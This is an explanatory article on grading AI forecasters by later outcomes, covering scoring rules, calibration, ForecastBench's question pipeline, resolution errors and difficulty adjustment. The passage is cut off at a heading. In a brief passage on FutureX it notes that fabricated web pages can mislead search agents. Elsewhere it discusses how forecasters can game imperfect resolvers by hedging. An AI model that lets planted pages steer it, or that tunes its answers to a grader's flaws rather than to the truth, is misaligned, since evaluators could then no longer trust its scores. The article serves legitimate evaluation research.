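# Grading AI by what happens later: forecasting questions, experimental results and real-world outcomes as delayed ground truth

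## What it means to grade an AI by a later outcome

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key prepared beforehand. The score is the share of the system's answers that match the key. The label used to grade each answer is called ground truth. Researchers can also ask a question that nobody can answer yet and take the label from what happens later. Weather services have long graded forecasts this way, comparing the forecast for a day with the rain that fell on it. Researchers now apply the method to language models and the agents built on them. They use questions about elections, conflicts and laboratory measurements, as well as work that agents deliver to software projects and paying clients.

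Interest in grading by later outcomes comes partly from problems with answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. They used outside specialists, and had several models attempt the questions as a cross-check. They passed 668 items as released, repaired 1,143, and could not establish whether the other 689 were valid, in some cases because experts disagreed. Some of the repairs fixed unclear wording or faulty worked solutions rather than wrong answers. On the items where the question or the answer was in error, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repair. That gain may be inflated, because the cross-check drew attention to items on which the models disagreed with the key. Even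 so, a good part of the apparent model error on the faulty items was error in the key.

AI systems become harder for people to grade as they improve. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argued that humans are necessarily poor proxies for the ground truth when a model's decisions are better than their own. In chess, the standard example, people cannot reliably grade an engine's individual moves, but they can see who won the game. The paper proposed testing models for contradictions. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which, and a consistent forecaster can still be wrong about everything. Once the tournament has been played, the forecasts can be graded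 against its results. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, likewise noted that forecasting questions are hard to answer when they are asked but easy to grade later, whereas people may fail to recognise a superior answer to an open problem in philosophy or science.

### From question to grade

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the gold standard is to run a forecaster on unresolved questions, wait, and then score it. The procedure has five steps. An example question, of a type that *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) generates from a public database of conflicts, is whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

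1. The organiser fixes the question and the rule for settling it. For Niger, the rule has to name the database, the starting count, the threshold and the date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, treat the resolution rule and date as part of the question itself.
2. The system answers, and the organiser records the answer with a timestamp while the outcome is still unknown to everyone. In the quarterly contest that forms the setting of *Programming Prescience* (2026), people build forecasting bots, but the bots must answer on their own and post each forecast with a rationale under the question. Rival bots' builders can read these posts, so a record of who answered when also matters for telling an independent forecast from a copied one.
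3. Everyone waits. The time between the forecast and the date on which the question is due to resolve is its horizon, and it can run from days to decades.
4. The organiser resolves the question, that is, looks up the count and declares yes or no under the rule from the first step.
5. A formula turns the recorded answer and the outcome into a score.

The organiser never needs to know more about Niger than the system does. Because the system answers before the outcome occurs, the outcome cannot have been in its training data. The drawback is the wait. Many researchers avoid it with a backtest, a test on past questions in which the system is meant to know only what was known at an earlier date. The outcome has already occurred by then, so it could have been in the training data.

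### Facts and decisions

The label can come from four kinds of outcome: events, experimental results, merged code and paid work. Events, such as the protest count, are the most familiar. For an experimental result, a model might predict whether switching off a particular gene will slow the growth of a cell culture, and a laboratory then measures the growth. For merged code, a coding agent submits a bug fix to an open-source project as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or close. For paid work, a client who needs a product animation decides whether the AI's version is worth the fee.

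Protests and growth rates are facts about the world. People may count or measure them badly, but the facts do not depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. Merges and payments, however, are decisions by people. A maintainer may close a correct fix because another one arrived first, or merge a fix with a fault that nobody noticed. Unlike an answer key, these decisions show whether someone with a stake in the work wanted it. They also bring back some of the original problem, because a person who cannot fully judge the work is again grading it.

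A decision can also make a prediction impossible to check. Fluri and colleagues mention models that predict whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court jails the suspect, nobody can check the prediction, and a grade based only on the suspects who went free covers a group selected by the court's decisions.

For code and paid work, the basic grade is a yes or no on each piece, summarized as a success rate. Forecasts need a more complex grading method because if a system gives an event a 70% chance, neither outcome shows whether 70% was right.

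### Scoring a probability

The most common solution is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 each time.

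The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.7 scores about 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Some papers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better. The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen scores 0.98 on the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. If the forecast was 1, the logarithmic score is infinite, and no later success can make up for it.

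Why square the difference? The reason appears when one works out the score a forecaster should expect. Suppose the event has true probability π. With probability π it happens and the score is (1 − *p*)²; with probability 1 − π it does not, and the score is *p*². The expected score is

π(1 − *p*)² + (1 − π)*p*² = *p*² − 2π*p* + π = (*p* − π)² + π(1 − π)

where the last step adds and subtracts π². The first term is the forecaster's error, and it vanishes only at *p* = π. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 and says so expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, as does retreating to 0.5, and a claim of certainty raises it to 0.30. The best policy is therefore to report what one believes.

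A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but two plausible alternatives are not. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *o*, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1, so the rule would reward exaggerated confidence. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same credit.

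The second term, π(1 − π), comes from chance and does not depend on *p*, so no skill in stating probabilities can remove it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. An average Brier score therefore depends on the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who correctly gives every coin toss a 50% chance will get a worse average score than a mediocre forecaster of rare disasters.

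The paper that introduced the score, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), lists ten forecasts of rain that can be used to check this. It rained on three of those occasions. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. In modern units, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7 and due entirely to chance. One who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 error in the forecast. The actual forecasts scored 0.095.

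That last figure is far below the floor of 0.21 because the floor applies only to a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another. For someone who can read the clouds, π differs each time and is often close to 0 or 1, so the chance term is smaller. How much of the outcome counts as chance therefore depends on the information available at the time of the forecast, and better information lowers the floor.

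Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that the split into error and chance applies to proper scoring rules in general, not just the Brier score. They call the error "divergence" and the chance "entropy". They also warn that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule means choosing which mistakes matter most, and Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration side by side.

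All of this assumes that the organiser resolves questions correctly. If 2% of resolutions are wrong, an event that is certain to happen will be recorded as happening only 98% of the time, so a forecaster who wants the best score should say 0.98 instead of 1. Paleka and colleagues show this effect for the logarithmic score, under which forecasters can gain by avoiding extreme probabilities. They note that Polymarket, a real-money betting platform, has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed resolutions.

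### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen and about 30% should not. Xu and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of the whole set of forecasts. Evaluators measure it by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events happened. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, so they were badly overconfident when they thought rain was likely.

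Good calibration can mislead, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask, for each one, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates gives each of them 1%. All 100 forecasts fall into one bin, and exactly 1% of them come true, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The success rate is then 20% in the 10% bin and zero in the 0.5% bin. This forecast is more useful than the first, although its calibration is worse.

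The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead here, with an average of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the ignorant one (lower is better). Had an outsider won, the informed forecaster would have scored slightly worse than the ignorant one, at 0.0104. Only an average over many such questions can separate skill from this kind of luck. Calibration doesn't measure sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

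### Early history

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published his score in 1950. He wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or manipulate their scores. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score two years later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied probability scoring to political forecasts, first in studies of experts that he published as a book in 2005, and then with the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The 101 questions of its first year drew an average of about 1,440 forecasts each, according to *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018). Public platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus continued the format,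 and their archives became test material for AI. In 2022 Zou and colleagues gathered 6,707 tournament questions into a data set called Autocast, with a news archive sorted by date so that a language model would see only articles from before the outcome. Their best model answered 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. These figures measure how often the models leaned the right way, not how good their probabilities were. About half of the questions had not yet resolved, so the team could use them for training, with the crowd's forecast in place of the answer, but not for testing.

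## How forecasting questions are written and resolved

Once an outcome becomes public, a question about it can no longer test foresight, so a live forecasting benchmark needs a steady supply of new questions and an efficient way to settle the old ones. The best-documented example is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024.

### How ForecastBench builds a round

Karger and colleagues take questions from two kinds of source. "Market" questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or post forecasts. "Dataset" questions come from public data that others keep up to date. These data come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest; FRED, a collection of economic statistics; DBnomics, which gathers statistics from national and international agencies; Yahoo! Finance; and Wikipedia.

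A program updates the question bank every night. It picks heavily traded questions from the forecasting websites, because such questions tend to be better written. It also makes questions from the data by filling in a template, as with the question about protests in Niger. Changing the country or the type of event yields thousands more. A language model then sorts the questions by topic and discards the poor ones.

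Templates are rigid, but they make the resolution rule exact. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days. A computer can settle this with two counts and a comparison. Another asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record a month later.

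Every two weeks the organisers draw a new round from the bank. The first rounds had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two events. By October 2025 a round had 500 questions, 250 market and 250 dataset. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead. In July 2024, for instance, they had to predict the temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, for dates from that month to July 2034.

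The program fixes the questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. In the summer of 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered questions from a subset of 200. AI teams receive their questions only 24 hours before the deadline, and there are so many that it would be hard to have people write the answers in that time.

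Resolution is also automatic. Each night the program looks up the latest figures for dataset questions that have come due and checks whether the forecasting websites have settled any market questions. In the original design, it provisionally grades forecasts on open market questions by their distance from the website's crowd forecast of the day before. Crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears, but until then a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd gets a bad grade.

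### The price in the prompt

Forecasters in ForecastBench also see a number with most questions. For a dataset question, it is the current value of the series, such as 17.95 degrees at Abbeville. For a market question, it is the website's probability on the day the program set the round's questions. Systems on the main "tournament" leaderboard get the market probability, while a separate "baseline" leaderboard tests models without it.

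A market price, unlike a temperature reading, is already a forecast, and usually a good one. Some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prices in its prompts, and in 26 of 122 cases the two were identical. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's data, found that all 90 market questions in the human survey also came with a price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

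Hiding the market price from a model does not fully prevent it from drawing on human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point to a question on Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. A model could have picked up their views in training or through a search engine, so if it matches the human crowd, it may have relied on those views.

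### FutureEval, FutureX and Prophet Arena

Metaculus supplies questions to ForecastBench but also runs its own evaluation, FutureEval. Metaculus launched it in February 2026, after holding tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes three parts:

- On the model leaderboard, the staff give every major AI model the same prompt and most of the open questions on Metaculus. Since the prompt is fixed, the ranking mainly reflects the models.
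- In the bot tournaments, outside developers enter systems of their own, with whatever search tools and instructions they choose. The main tournament has $50,000 in prizes and starts afresh every four months. The summer 2026 edition was to have 300 to 500 questions. A smaller one, MiniBench, has $1,000 in prizes and runs every two weeks, so developers find out sooner whether a change to their bot helped.
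- A panel of hand-picked professionals, the Pro Forecasters, answers some of the tournament questions each season.

The professionals and the bots therefore face the same questions in the same months, whereas in mid-2026 ForecastBench was still comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead that season, by a margin well within what chance could produce. But a tournament that has to pay out prizes every few months can only use questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, although nobody can grade the longest-range forecasts until the 2030s.

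Two other live benchmarks differ mainly in what the AI system can read. FutureX, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities launched in 2025, tests agents that search the web. Its software collects new questions from websites every day and collects the answers after the event. FutureX found that fabricated web pages could mislead the agents. This is a particular danger in live forecasting, because anyone with money on an outcome could publish a false report while the question is still open. Prophet Arena, from a group at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. It gives every model the same news and market data, so search skill doesn't affect the scores and models are less exposed to fabricated pages.

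### Questions written by AI

Templates are easy to use but produce repetitive questions, and good human question writers are slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes an alternative in which AI agents research the web, write the questions and resolve them. The system produced 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. According to FutureSearch, the forecasting company that built it, the questions covered news, business and technology between October and December 2025. The agents write each question before the outcome exists, which avoids the hindsight that affects questions generated from old news.

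Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in the firm's own trials, AI-written questions on complex topics relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous resolution rules, or missed the political context that would have made them useful. FutureSearch replies in effect that human writers have the same trouble, since Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, as Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters and FutureSearch sells forecasts by AI. Good Judgment published no error rate for its trials, so the two accounts are hard to compare. The 8% figure does show that many defective questions remain after careful human editing.

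### How resolution fails

Even a detailed resolution rule often leaves some ambiguity. One Metaculus question in the first ForecastBench survey was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real image or recording. The rule defines a major election as one with more than 3 million votes. It also requires the deepfake to show the politician, a condition missing from the headline. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether a campaign manager's statement would count, or a politician's claim that blamed both a deepfake and a bad economy. The forecaster therefore also has to guess how the person resolving the question will interpret the rule.

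Traders have reason to argue over such gaps when money is at stake. FutureSearch says settlement disputes are endemic on Polymarket and Kalshi, and gives a market about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as an example. ForecastBench labels each market question with the website's settlement, so if Polymarket settles a question wrongly, every AI system that answered correctly gets a bad grade.

Dataset questions avoid arguments over wording, but changes in how the data are collected or corrected can affect their answers. From January 2025, ACLED added three new sources for Haiti, which raised its event counts there by about 5%. The earlier counts do not include those sources. Suppose forecasters were asked in late 2024 whether violent events in Haiti would rise by at least 10%. Half of that rise could have come from the new sources rather than from more violence. ForecastBench also resolves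 dataset questions from the latest available data, so a later correction by ACLED can change an answer from yes to no.

Automated resolvers that read the web also make errors, at a reported rate of 1 to 5% for one such pipeline. Dates are a likely cause, because a resolver has to establish whether an event happened before the deadline. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that supplies forecasters with news, 47 specialists checked 500 items found by an AI search agent. The agent had the publication date right in only 61% of cases, or 81% when only items on which two further AI agents agreed were kept. These items were background articles, not question resolutions, so the percentages do not carry over directly, but a resolver that relies on the same kind of search faces the same difficulty with dates.

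Because of wrong labels, hedging can pay better than honesty even when errors are rare. If an event has true probability π and a resolver flips a share ε of all labels at random, the event will appear in the records as having happened with probability

π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)ε

For π = 0.99 and ε = 0.03, this is 0.9603 + 0.0003, or about 0.96. The table gives the expected logarithmic score (lower is better) of an honest forecaster and of one who hedges.

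| Forecast | All labels correct | 3% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (honest) | 0.056 | 0.191 |
| 0.96 (hedged) | 0.073 | 0.166 |

The honest forecaster scores better than the hedger when all labels are correct, but worse when 3% are wrong. When the label is "yes", the honest forecaster beats the hedger by only 0.03, but when it is "no", the honest forecaster loses by 1.39. One wrong "no" therefore cancels the advantage from about 45 correct labels. The Brier score also favours the hedger with 3% errors, but by less than 0.001, which is a good reason to prefer it when a machine resolves the questions.

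Dominus found that half of the market questions in ForecastBench had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On such questions, a confident forecast is usually right, and a wrong label lowers a forecaster's score the most. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A resolver that finds no report of an event will probably record that it did not happen, even if it did happen somewhere with few journalists. A forecaster could then improve its score by leaning towards "no" on obscure events, because it would be predicting what the resolver records rather than what happens.

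### What the question mix leaves out

A benchmark's average score depends on what its questions are about. Karger and colleagues published a count, by source and topic, of the valid questions in the ForecastBench bank, from which the organisers draw the questions for each round.

| Source | Kind | Questions | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | dataset | 3,220 | security and defence (all) |
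| Polymarket | market | 914 | sports (468) |
| Metaculus | market | 722 | science and technology (172) |
| Yahoo! Finance | dataset | 509 | economics and business (all) |
| Wikipedia | dataset | 428 | healthcare and biology (215) |
| Manifold | market | 372 | unclassified (151) |
| FRED | dataset | 166 | economics and business (all) |
| DBnomics | dataset | 52 | environment and energy (all) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | market | 19 | unclassified (6) |
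| Total | | 6,402 | |

Half of the bank came from ACLED, a conflict database. The rounds are less lopsided because the original design called for an equal number of questions from each source, spread evenly over topics within each source. If the organisers still divide the 250 dataset questions equally among five sources, ACLED supplies 50 of them, a tenth of the round. Some sources are too small for an exactly equal split. The RAND site, for example, had only 19 questions.

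Equal sampling cannot add topics that the sources do not cover. All 335 questions on politics and government came from the forecasting websites, as did all but one of the 259 on science and technology. The benchmark's coverage of those subjects therefore depends on what the websites' users like to forecast. Paleka and colleagues warn that these users favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and that there is little evidence that skill on such questions carries over to other questions.

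The division between market and dataset questions is also not sharp. The Forecasting Research Institute has described market questions as the ones that often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could approach both with a database of past results, much as with a dataset question. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the criticism, but the examples support it. Good Judgment does not say how common such questions are.

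As of July 2026, every ForecastBench question had a yes-or-no answer, so the benchmark could not test whether an AI system can forecast a number, such as next year's growth rate, or say how uncertain that number is. It also does not test the choice of questions, which Good Judgment considers a large part of its work for clients.

The organisers have recognised some of these gaps. In 2024, Karger and colleagues were already adding data to even out the topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists the same nine sources but announces updated dataset questions for that autumn. It also announces "quantile" questions, in which forecasters give a number that the outcome has, say, a 90% chance of staying below. The institute did not say how the new dataset questions would be divided among the sources,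 so ACLED's share could have risen or fallen.

### Conditional and causal questions

The forecasts that would help most with a decision are harder to grade than any of these. A government considering a policy wants to know what will happen if it adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, explains why such conditional questions have been rare. If the condition fails, the question is void and a prediction market has to refund every bet. An AI system needs no refund, but its forecast still goes ungraded. If policies each have a 10% chance of adoption, about nine in ten forecasts of what would happen after adoption will never be graded.

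Asking about both branches of a conditional question does not help much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of recession if a tax rises and 20% if it does not. The tax will either rise or not, so only one of these forecasts can be graded. The ten-point difference between them, which is the figure that matters to the government, cannot be checked against any outcome.

The combination questions in the early ForecastBench rounds partly avoided this problem. They asked for the probability of each of four outcomes for a pair of events: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. One of the four always happens, so the question is never void. Dividing the probability of "both" by the total probability of the first event gives the conditional forecast. But if the first event does not happen, the outcome provides no evidence about what would have followed it. Language models did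 markedly worse than superforecasters on these questions in 2024, even though Karger and colleagues had estimated the human answers by assuming the two events were independent. According to Alexander, the institute also found about a year before the essay that AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

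A correct conditional forecast can still lead to the wrong decision. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win, and then continue after the election. Suppose the economy before an election is equally likely to be weak or strong. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows in 50% of the weak cases and 10% of the strong ones, whoever wins. A perfect forecaster would then put the chance of recession at 42% if the opposition wins and 18% if it loses, even though the election has no effect on the economy.

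A causal question, about what the election itself changes, never resolves because nobody can rerun the year with the other party in office. Alexander reports a proposal to get at the answer by adding the suspected common causes to the conditional question. In the example, a forecaster who considered weak and strong economies separately would see that the winner makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right factors, and no later event will show that one is missing.

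Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts against real outcomes in *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. They can save a game, play on from that point many times and count how often, for example, one empire conquers another. They can then reload the save, change one thing, such as a declaration of war, and count again. The difference between the two counts is the effect of the change. The researchers can also make any condition come true, so no conditional question has to be voided.

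Replaying a game a thousand times also improves the label, because it gives a frequency where a real election gives only one yes or no. Researchers can compare a forecast of 70% directly with an observed rate of, say, 64%, without most of the chance that makes single outcomes hard to interpret.

It is uncertain whether results from a game apply to politics or economics. Alexander argues that, although the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in both settings. That is a guess, and it may be wrong because *Freeciv* has written rules and a limited set of possible causes, while in a real economy much of the difficulty is working out what the causes are. A system that confuses correlation with causation even in the game would be hard to trust outside it, but success in the game would not remove the need to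 test the system elsewhere.

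## How forecasters are compared when they answered different questions

A benchmark that draws new questions every two weeks gives each new model a different test. Bastani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had answered none of the questions that ForecastBench's superforecasters answered in July 2024. Comparing raw Brier scores would confuse the forecasters' skill with the difficulty of their questions, and difficulty usually accounts for more of the variation. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analysed forecasts by seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variance in their scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, though seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributed 62% of the variance to question difficulty.

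Murphy's results also show how the mix of questions can distort a comparison. On a scale where higher is better, Murphy's forecasting agent scored 73.3 across two ForecastBench rounds, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 but entered only the first. Murphy's agent scored 71.9 in that round, so its lead on the questions both had answered was 1.4 points rather than 2.8, and could easily have been due to chance. The safest remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions they have all answered, but GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

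### Linking forecasters through shared questions

Statisticians often handle this problem with a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question, plus an error:

score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = α*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ* + error

Lower Brier scores are better, so a low α means a good forecaster and a high γ means a hard question. A computer finds the α and γ values that best fit the observed scores. The method can compare two forecasters who have no questions in common, as long as a third has answered questions from both sets. The table gives invented average Brier scores for such a case.

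| Forecaster | Early questions | Late questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none answered |
| Older AI model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI model | none answered | 0.17 |

The older AI model did 0.06 worse on the late questions, so the method treats them as 0.06 harder. The newer model's score of 0.17 on the late questions is then equivalent to 0.11 on the early ones. This adjustment reduces the newer model's gap behind the superforecasters from 0.07 to 0.01.

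This calculation assumes that the older AI model was equally good in both periods. That is doubtful, because without a search tool, a language model's knowledge of current events goes out of date after its training cutoff. If this ageing caused 0.02 of the decline, the late questions were only 0.04 harder, and the newer model's equivalent score is 0.13 instead of 0.11. Ignoring this ageing therefore makes the newer model look better than it is. ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But a comparison across two years then needs a chain of several models, and errors can build up along it.

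The method also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. But a question that requires looking up hundreds of past values may be hard for people and easy for an AI system, and a single difficulty number can't represent both.

ForecastBench uses fixed effects for its dataset questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) makes a simpler correction by subtracting the average Brier score of all the systems that answered a question from each system's score on it. This works well if the same systems answered every question. If only weak systems answered a question, it looks harder than it is, and a mediocre forecast gets too much credit.

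### The market and other forecasters as yardsticks

Market questions come with a ready-made measure of difficulty, the error of the market itself. If *m* is the market's probability on the day the forecasts were due, the adjusted score on ForecastBench's main "tournament" leaderboard is

(*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Without the constant, a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the market gives an event 90%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The forecaster scores 0.04 and the market 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03. On another question the market says 60%, the forecaster says 50%, and the event does not happen. The raw score is much worse, at 0.25, but the market scored 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.11.

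This adjustment doesn't need a chain of models, but it assumes that the market is equally hard to beat at all times. If market prices were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, perhaps because AI systems had begun to trade, a forecaster of constant skill would get a worse adjusted score in 2026. People who forecast in 2024 would then have an unearned advantage over the AI systems of 2026. If prices had become less accurate, the AI systems would have the advantage.

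The "baseline" leaderboard, which ranks AI models without tools, uses fixed effects for market questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the price on the due date is a suitable reference only for systems that can look things up.

Metaculus compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. In the formula that Murphy gives, the peer score is

peer score = 100 × (ln *q* − ln *G*)

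where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and *G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave it. A forecaster who gave 80% to the actual outcome, when the others' mean was 60%, scores about +29. If everyone answers once, the peer scores on a question add up to zero. A bot of constant skill will therefore see its score fall when stronger bots enter, which makes peer scores from different seasons hard to compare.

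### The Brier Index

Few readers can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. In March 2026 ForecastBench switched to a more readable scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. The superforecasters' overall Brier score at the time, 0.086, converts to an index of 70.6, the same as for someone who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. Someone who leaned the right way on every question, but always with a probability of 51%, would have an index of only 51, so the index is not the share of questions that a forecaster got right.

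The square root enlarges differences between good forecasters. Cutting the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds one point to the index, while cutting it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores as a straight line, and changing the scale alone moved the projected date at which AI would match the superforecasters from March to May 2027.

Kučinskas and colleagues also wrote that the index is strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. The error matters little in practice because ForecastBench takes the square root after averaging over many questions. The more questions there are, the less a forecaster can gain by exaggerating.

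But the change of scale can affect the overall ranking, which uses the average of a forecaster's market index and dataset index. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, and another has 0.09 and 0.10. The second has the better average Brier score (0.095 against 0.10), but the first has the better average index (70.0 against 69.2). The institute said that the switch did not change the rankings, but this is guaranteed only for rankings within each question type.

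ForecastBench applies the index to adjusted scores, which can be negative. It first adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, a constant that Dominus calls the anchor. Dominus recomputed the superforecasters' market score for 11 August 2026 as follows:

1. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' mean Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score.
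2. The anchor was 0.0769. Adding it to −0.0173 gives 0.0596.
3. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so the index is 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard.

### Does the adjustment work?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method in simulations where it could check each ranking against the correct one. It measured the agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Dominus reports the results:

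| Ranking method | Correlation with the correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (improvement on a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The improvement over raw scores is large, but the institute designed both the method and the simulations, so a check on real forecasts is useful. Dominus made one with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. When the market's Brier score was 0.03 higher on a question, the average forecaster's score was only about 0.02 higher. Subtracting the market's full error therefore over-corrects for difficulty, and makes an average forecaster who gets hard questions look better than it should.

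The bias was much smaller among strong forecasters. When Dominus corrected for it, the superforecasters' adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. The bias could therefore misplace entries in the middle of the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain the superforecasters' result.

### When the market price is in the prompt

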